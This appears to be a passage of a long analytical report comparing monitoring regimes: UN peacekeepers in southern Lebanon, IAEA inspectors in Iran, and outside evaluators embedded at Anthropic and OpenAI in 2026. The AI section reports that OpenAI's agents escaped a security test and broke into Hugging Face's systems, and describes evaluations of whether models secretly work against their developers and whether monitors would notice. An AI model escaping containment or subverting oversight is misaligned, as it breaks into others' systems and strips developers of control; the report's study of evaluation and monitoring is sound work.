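By the time of the 2026 war, the Security Council had already decided to end the mission. On 28 August 2025 it voted unanimously to extend UNIFIL's mandate "for a final time", until 31 December 2026, and gave the force a year after that to leave. The United States initially wanted to close the mission within six months, Euronews reported. The possibility of an American veto was enough to get the Council to agree to end it. China's representative complained of the insistence of one permanent member, without naming it, according to L'Orient Today.

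Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said UNIFIL had "failed in its mission" and let Hezbollah become a regional threat, according to Khaleej Times' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission 'for a final time'*. Trump administration officials thought the mission wasted money and delayed the Lebanese army from taking charge. Good evidence supports part of this criticism. Hezbollah built up a large arsenal in the zone while about 10,000 peacekeepers patrolled it, and Israel, not UNIFIL, exposed tunnels under the Blue Line in 2018. Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal* (2026) reports that the Israeli army also said in November 2026 that it had found weapons 100 to 250 metres from UN posts, though no independent source has confirmed this.

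In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026), UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, answers that "my mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah", only to support the Lebanese army. The peacekeepers also point to 17 years of relative calm after 2006. Algeria's ambassador called the peacekeepers indispensable, and Lebanese officials said their army had too little money and too few soldiers to patrol the whole area alone.

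Abagnara is right that UNIFIL had no duty to disarm anyone, but it was supposed to help keep the zone clear, and it missed or could not reach much of what Hezbollah was hiding there. The calm is weak evidence in UNIFIL's favour, because both sides had reason to fear another war. But these failings are a reason to give monitors better access to the zone, not to remove them. The Lebanese army announced in January 2026 that it had finished removing Hezbollah's weapons there. Israel says that the first rockets of 2 March came from a site it had repeatedly reported to that army. If so, the zone still needed someone to check the army's claim.

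The case against UNIFIL also largely omits Israel's conduct, which the mission monitors too. UNIFIL reports daily violations by Israeli forces, including demolitions, airstrikes and the building of military roads.

### After 31 December

The United States, Lebanon and Israel reached an agreement on 26 June 2026 under which Israeli troops would withdraw gradually while the Lebanese army deployed and disarmed armed groups. Yeni Şafak's *UN Council to decide UNIFIL future as 2026 mandate ends* reports that the agreement mentions neither UNIFIL nor resolution 1701. Each side is supposed to act in return for the other's compliance, so someone has to check both the disarmament and the withdrawal, and progress has stalled.

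At the Council's request, the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026) had set out three designs for a smaller UN force.

| Option | Unarmed observers | Armed troops to protect them | Total with support staff | Ability to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 3,700 | About 5,525 | Most of the Blue Line directly; patrols up to the Litani |
| 2 | 285 | 1,950 | About 3,370 | Some of the Blue Line directly; inspections up to the Litani |
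| 3 | 215 | 1,250 | About 1,980 | The Blue Line and a few kilometres north; some inspections up to the Litani |

The largest option has more than ten armed soldiers for every observer, and even the smallest has almost six. None could cover the whole line continuously without cameras, drones and other technology. Protecting observers makes a monitoring mission expensive, which makes it easier for critics to call it wasteful.

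The Council has not chosen any of the three. American officials have suggested a civilian force or a private contractor. Lebanon and Hezbollah reject a contractor, and Israel has rejected a mainly European force. France is preparing a resolution that would let UNIFIL keep monitoring violations, clearing mines and escorting convoys while it withdraws, without extending its mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026) reports that talks between France and the United States had produced no breakthrough by 4 December.

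Without a new resolution, about 1,000 peacekeepers will leave each month from January, and they expect to finish handing over their bases in September. Most of the bases are in areas where Israeli troops are present and the Lebanese army is not, so some handovers may happen only on paper, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*. About 11,000 people still live in the occupied strip and depend on UN escorts to get in and out. Outside investigators also depend on the escorts because Israel restricts access to the area. The Human Rights Watch researcher who visited in November could enter only with a UNIFIL patrol.

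### Who gained from blinding the monitors

In Ukraine, the separatists and Russia gained most from obstructing the monitors. The separatists had more weapons in forbidden areas, and Russia was concealing its supplies to them. Ukraine usually benefited from the mission's reports, but about 13% of the weapons in forbidden areas in 2020 were on its side, so individual Ukrainian commanders had a reason to shoot at monitoring drones even when their government wanted the drones to fly.

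Until 2023 Hezbollah had the most to hide from the peacekeepers in Lebanon. Since Israel's army moved in, they have been watching demolitions and an occupation, and Israel now gains the most from having fewer witnesses. It can use its own drones and satellites to look for Hezbollah's weapons, so it loses little when UNIFIL leaves. "We trust only our own soldiers," Danon said in November. Hezbollah, whose supporters used to attack the peacekeepers as spies, now says it would accept UNIFIL or another force with a UN mandate. North Korea and China had likewise wanted to keep the neutral inspectors whose work hurt the other side more.

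Attacks and roadblocks limited what both missions could report, but both kept reporting. The monitors in Ukraine published daily counts of shooting until the invasion, because they could hear explosions from far away. They knew far less about what crossed the border at night. UNIFIL's radars recorded 52,514 firings from south to north between February and June 2026 and 6,929 in the other direction, although the mission was cancelling a quarter of its journeys. Radar cannot detect tank shells or missiles fired from aircraft, or show whether a village cellar contains rockets. Peacekeepers usually have to go and look, and both Hezbollah's supporters and the Israeli army could stop them.

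## Nuclear inspectors in Iran from 2021 to 2026

On 23 June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop near Karaj, outside Tehran, where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They destroyed one of the four surveillance cameras that the IAEA kept there. Iran blamed Israel and began to investigate whether the attackers had used the cameras. The agency could not film the workshop again for six months. Four years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear plants, and by November 2026 no inspector had been back inside them.

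Nobody was aiming at the inspectors in either case. Foreign attackers hit the country they were inspecting, and that country then kept them out.

### What safeguards check

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections known as safeguards. Iran must report how much nuclear material it holds, supply the designs of its plants and let inspectors verify both. They look for signs that Iran has diverted declared material from peaceful use or secretly produced more at a declared plant. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope U-235, the agency aims to find out within a month whether roughly enough for one bomb has gone missing.

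Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and seals to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been. With the record intact, an inspector who weighed a cylinder in March only has to check in April that nobody has opened it. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure everything again, and the new total does not show what happened during the gap.

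Inspectors can at least compare the new uranium total with the last one they verified. Centrifuges are harder to account for, because if nobody recorded how many a workshop made, inspectors can count every machine Iran shows them and still not know whether others exist.

### Six months without cameras at Karaj

The 2015 nuclear deal had let inspectors into Iran's centrifuge workshops. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended this access in February 2021. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) describes a stopgap in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings until governments restored the deal. The agency therefore could not view the footage from its cameras at the Karaj workshop.

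After the sabotage, Iran took down all four cameras and did not let the IAEA examine them until 4 September. One camera's data storage unit was missing. Iran said the attack had destroyed the records. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, found the disappearance "very strange". In November, Iran told the agency that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. Grossi "categorically" rejected that theory, according to AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021).

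Grossi also said that nobody could tamper with the cameras, which was too sweeping. Anyone with physical access to a device can usually alter it, and American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in the UN's camera relays in Iraq. But the recordings never left Iran, so to get pictures, the attackers would have needed a method that the agency itself lacked. Neither AFP nor Masterson reports evidence that they found one.

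The suspicion also helped Iran, which cited its investigation as a reason to keep inspectors away while the workshop started up again in August. By mid-November the workshop had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Masterson cites. On 1 December the agency confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium with 166 advanced centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant. When asked whether they came from Karaj, Grossi said that would be "a logical conclusion".

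Iran accepted new cameras on 15 December, after Washington threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors. The sabotage had stopped the workshop for about two months and led to a six-month gap in the inspectors' records. If the sabotage was meant to limit Iran's supply of centrifuges, the delay was not worth the gap, because other governments now knew less about how many Iran had. Governments never restored the deal. In June 2026 the agency still could not give any figure for Iran's centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

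### A visit planned for the day the bombing began

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had asked Iran for years to explain. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel complex there, but the agency still does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

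The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, and they ended on 24 June. The agency had stopped its work in Iran when the strikes began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn every inspector for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, decided that certain conditions had been met.

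Later that summer Iran proposed its own rules. The IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes the draft. The agency would have to request access to undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, Iran would send a written report and then negotiate the next steps. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement, but he offered to take its security concerns into account.

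Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. Iran promised a report on the bombed sites and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", and the agency would keep giving advance notice of visits to other sites. Within two days the agency had announced inspections at undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan. According to the IAEA's November report, Iran at first allowed only one, at a research reactor in Tehran. Iran opened more sites later that autumn but never sent the promised report on the bombed sites.

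On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. That can only partly explain Iran's decision, because Iran had already publicly called the agreement void.

Inspectors kept working at the undamaged sites through the winter. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency then stopped work for a second time.

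| Period | Bushehr nuclear power plant | Other facilities undamaged in June 2025 | Facilities attacked in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | No visits | No visits | No visits |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Repeated visits | 9 of 10 visited at least once | No visits |
| 28 February to November 2026 | Visits in June and September | No visits | No visits |

The middle row is the most informative because it covers six months when nobody was bombing Iran. Inspectors travelled safely to Tehran and Isfahan during that time. They visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They still could not enter any bombed plant. Danger to inspectors does not explain this well, although Iran's fear of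 another attack turned out to be justified.

Bushehr stayed open even during the 2026 war, when attacks damaged a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. FDD (2026), an American policy institute critical of Iran, says the plant stayed open because Russia insisted.

### Referral to the Security Council

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim deal to end the war. Grossi signalled that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the deal, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). Iran refused access to the bombed sites almost at once, on 23 June according to AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), and the fighting later resumed. In August Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter damaged sites until a protocol for inspections under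 wartime conditions was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but the Board had put this off at five meetings since June 2025 to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the referral was still based on the old uranium traces, not the closed sites.

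Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility". The referral has not improved inspectors' access to the bombed plants.

Grossi tried a softer approach in his November report and encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

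### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, up from 17.7 kilograms in November 2021. Weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90%, which is not far above that level. The agency based its estimate on information Iran had supplied by the day before the bombing, its own earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records.

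As an estimate for that day it was good. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, leaving only 8 to be estimated. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. If the whole stock was at 60%, it held

$$\frac{440.9\times 0.60}{25}\approx 10.6$$

significant quantities, which is where the often-quoted ten weapons come from. Iran would have to enrich the uranium further to use it in a weapon of standard design. By the same calculation, the unverified 8 kilograms came to about a fifth of one significant quantity.

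The figure is a much less reliable estimate of what Iran has now. Bombs may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some. On 13 June Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials", and Grossi reminded him that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has declared nothing about the stock since. The total could have risen if Iran has a working, undiscovered enrichment plant. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed plants.

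The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* reports that Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant part of the stock was in the Isfahan tunnels. In February, commercial satellite images had shown vehicles regularly moving around the entrance, but inspectors could not tell what they were doing. If 200 kilograms are there, the rest of the stock is up to 240 kilograms, enough for nearly six weapons by the agency's measure.

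Even full access would not make inspectors as certain about Iran's uranium stock as they were in June 2025. Iran stored the uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air, so the contents of a burst cylinder would now be contamination in the rubble. If Iran opened every site and said the bombs had scattered a tenth of the stock, inspectors might never be able to confirm that all of it was in the debris. That tenth would be 44 kilograms, slightly more than one significant quantity. UN inspectors had a similar problem with the germ weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed.

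### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iran has accused the agency of bias as well as of endangering its sites. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that Iran accused Grossi of partiality and that the Board's finding came one day before the first bombs fell. The vote almost certainly did not cause the attack, because a 12-day air campaign takes much longer than a day to prepare, but it may have made the attack easier to defend in public.

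A separate question is whether the agency's information helped choose or destroy targets. Its quarterly reports go to member governments, including those of the United States and Israel, and the four it issued on Iran between September 2025 and June 2026 became public within about a week. These four reports give uranium stocks by enrichment level and describe activity visible in satellite images. They do not include the floor plans that the agency keeps in its files.

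One incident gave Iran some grounds for its worry. On 14 May 2025, two inspectors took pages from a document about Fordow's design to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's office at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. In August, after the United States had bombed Fordow, Iran barred the two inspectors. The agency called this unjustified, saying the pages had not left its control in a way that breached confidentiality. It acknowledged that the pages described part of the interior but said they contained nothing that compromised the site's security.

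There is no public evidence that anyone outside the agency saw the pages. American planners probably did not need them, since Western intelligence had found Fordow by 2009, before any inspector had been inside. Still, the agency was judging its own mistake, so a host country about to be bombed would reasonably want more than the agency's assurance.

On 27 February 2026 the agency reported for the first time where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, naming the Isfahan tunnels, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*. The second war began the next day. That attack, too, must have been planned well before the report, though the timing again looks suspicious. That spring the agency listed damage at Natanz, Bushehr and a heavy water plant, but not at the tunnels. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) does include Isfahan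 among the sites hit again during the war.

Iran's argument about future visits is stronger. Gharibabadi said the request to inspect damaged sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN inspectors not allowed to visit damaged nuclear sites*. Inspections could easily have that effect, though nobody has shown that it is the agency's aim. Inspectors inside Fordow would see how deep the bombs went and which machines survived, and they would report to a Board on which the United States sits. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said he is weighing new strikes. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the information that proves compliance also makes an attack more useful.

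Western governments have mostly argued that inspections are possible and required, rather than addressing the objection about what Washington would learn from them. They say there is no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out and that Iran cannot suspend its obligations, as in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Britain, France and Germany also stressed in March that they had taken no part in the strikes (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026)), but the United States, which made the same demands of Iran, had carried out the strikes.

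Yet this fear does not explain all of Iran's refusals. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the new Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, where inspectors would have seen no bomb damage. Iran did not take up the offer. It could argue that the drawings, or a report on where its uranium is, would give an attacker new targets. But everyone already knows where the small research reactors are, and inspectors have not seen them since visiting in the winter. Iran has also stopped talking to the agency altogether about the old uranium traces, which that argument would not explain either.

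Managed access might reduce the risk. Iran could bring surviving uranium cylinders to an agreed building, where inspectors could weigh them without seeing the bombed halls. The United States would still learn roughly how much uranium had survived, and satellites could spot the cylinders being moved, so Iran would probably want a reliable ceasefire first.

### Iran's legal defence

In September, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He argued that international law lets a state suspend a treaty obligation when events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also said that the lost continuity of knowledge resulted directly from the war and that the agency had stopped inspecting first.

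The agency stopped inspections first, but its September 2025 report says Iran agreed to the halt. Within weeks, the agency was asking to return. Najafi also told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with a law suspending cooperation.

Inspections can fairly be called impossible during bombardment. That description fits less well for the quiet months of late 2025, or for June 2026, when inspectors worked at Bushehr five weeks after Iran had reported an attack on the site. In February, Iran had said that removing the threat of attack would create the conditions for cooperation. Grossi replied that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. The text of the agreement supported his position, but he could not make Iran comply with it or protect the country from the governments that had bombed it.

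### What each cause cost the inspectors

Iran blames the war for the inspectors' ignorance, and Western governments blame Iran. The losses have three causes, which overlap in time.

| Cause | What inspectors lost | What renewed access could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's restrictions since February 2021 | Access to centrifuge workshops and undeclared locations; early designs of new plants | Knowledge of future production, but perhaps not the number of centrifuges made since 2021 |
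| The strikes of 2025 and 2026 | The visit planned for 13 June 2025; all inspections at the start of each war; the chance to weigh any uranium the bombs scattered | Most of the uranium count |
| Iran's refusals since July 2025 | All reports and visits concerning the bombed sites; since mid-2026, nearly all visits elsewhere | A current inventory, but not a record of what happened in the meantime |

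In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity outside the declared plants. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires it to hand over a new plant's design as soon as it decides to build. Under the older rule, Iran could wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. If Iran had followed the modified rule, inspectors should have known where the new Isfahan plant was long before the bombing.

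The strikes interrupted the agency's record of Iran's 60% enriched uranium, which had been nearly complete the day before. The agency's one-month target date for checking that uranium passed in mid-July 2025, when the bombing had stopped but Iran's new law was in force. From then until the end of February 2026, Iran's refusal to allow access was the main obstacle. Blame for the months since is harder to divide, because Iran has been refusing access during a war that it did not start and in which the sites in question have been hit repeatedly.

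## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two rival American AI companies, promised to let outsiders work in their offices and study their unreleased AI models, though no treaty required it. Iran, by contrast, kept inspectors out of its bombed plants even though its safeguards agreement obliged it to admit them.

The companies call these outsiders embedded evaluators. They stay for weeks or months, with access to internal systems, records and staff. They look for signs that a model is dangerous or works against its developers' intentions, and check whether the company's safeguards would catch it.

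Earlier outside testing gave evaluators much less access. A company usually let them use a nearly finished model over the internet shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the purpose as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. In June 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. METR received access to the model, its unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. Tests of a finished model can also miss behaviour that appears during training or while the company's own staff use it.

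### Two pledges on 12 September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

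In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. The three investigators had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

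OpenAI tried out a longer visit at about the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and worked on company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

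The Soviets also escorted American inspectors at their missile bases and controlled the cameras. But those inspectors reported everything to their own government, while the evaluators at OpenAI gave their full report only to OpenAI.

A month after the pledges, both companies were still negotiating over what outside reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that they had sought significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competing companies. But an evaluator may need those same details, such as how a company trained a model, to explain a risk.

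### Six arrangements

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and one with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced partnerships on 16 November with METR and three other research groups: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which examines how companies test their models; and Goodfire, which builds tools for seeing what happens inside a model as it works.

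| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Scope | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | 6 | No end date reported | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR's own donors |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Unclear | Investment planned over five years | Attempts to make models misbehave; tests of safeguards | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Apollo | 6 | Four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Unclear |
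| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Unclear | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a study of monitoring, still under discussion | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Unclear | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own safety tests | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Unclear | Watching training runs and correcting faults | Unclear |

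At Anthropic, METR's six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

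The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share details of it when the assessment really requires them. METR also keeps the team's work from the rest of its staff, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

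The arrangements differ most in what evaluators may publish. A redaction right is a contract term that lets the host company remove specified kinds of information from the published report.

| Arrangement | Access | Redaction right | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow categories fixed in advance | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions |
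| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's; more limited at first | Unclear | More limited than METR's for now |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect them |
| OpenAI and METR | Versions of the model saved during the selected run, plus its transcripts and monitoring records | Unclear | Unclear |
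| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, safety tests and documents; approved researchers | Unclear | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems | Unclear | Will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic doesn't give every outside evaluator the same terms as METR. It has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access once the review is done.

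OpenAI's largest published commitment of outside staff is its arrangement with Apollo, under which six people will work for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI is giving Apollo access to unreleased models and training data, and Apollo says it will list the questions it could not assess. Outside testers had no comparable arrangement in 2025.

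The evaluators still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. METR can decide what to look for, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length, thezvi objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's planned second visit may partly fill that gap, since it is supposed to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

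OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the groups "pilot" assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. The accord requires less than Altman had promised.

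The narrow scope also limits how much a report that finds no problems should reassure people. As with the searches in Iraq, this depends on how likely the evaluators were to find a problem if one existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader puts the chance of a serious hidden problem at 20%. If broad access gives evaluators an 80% chance of finding such a problem, a clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. If narrow access gives them only a 25% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 16%. A company that wants credit for a clean report therefore has its own reason to grant broad access, at least if readers pay attention to the scope.

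### What an OpenAI employee can tell Apollo

Conversations with staff matter because evaluators do not know which records to ask for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. Apollo's agreement sets several conditions on these conversations.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell an Apollo researcher that OpenAI cut a safety test short. If the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo cannot publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Any follow-up about confidential information must also go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

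Formal confirmation is useful because one engineer may misunderstand a test that others ran properly. The right to report a refusal is also valuable, and the evaluators who visited OpenAI in July had no comparable right to disclose redactions. But an engineer who would speak only in confidence gets little protection, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a detail that few people know, managers may be able to guess who mentioned it.

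### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him he was fired "because of the way I communicated with METR". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody specified what he had said or put the reason in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI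 employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. Wang did not describe a similar conversation, but warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next".

OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and spoke of a "significant breach of trust". The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who alleged that the three had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, but it has not published its evidence.

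Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee who spends weeks helping investigators understand a break-in will probably share some detail that a strict manager considers off limits. A company annoyed by that employee's public warnings may then enforce a rule it would otherwise have overlooked.

Evaluators may lose information even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal, because its remaining staff know that a colleague whose duties included talking to METR lost his job over how he did it, and they do not know what he did wrong. The list of approved contacts that OpenAI introduced in November might help a little, since it shows some employees that they are allowed to talk. But it does not show them how much they may say, and it probably discourages everyone else from talking.

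The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut off METR, which was one of the four groups named six weeks later. But Balesni said he watched outside auditors in his last week negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. All three now regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

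### Who pays the evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research, signed the letter.

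Accenture appears to fail the second test. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell Anthropic's Claude models to large companies. Accenture said about 30,000 of its staff would train on Claude and tens of thousands of its programmers would use Anthropic's coding tool. Faculty, the AI business that leads the evaluation work, is part of Accenture.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fees, because a damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its own clients. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture $1 billion in fees over that period, that would be $200 million a year for a firm with annual revenue of about $70 billion.

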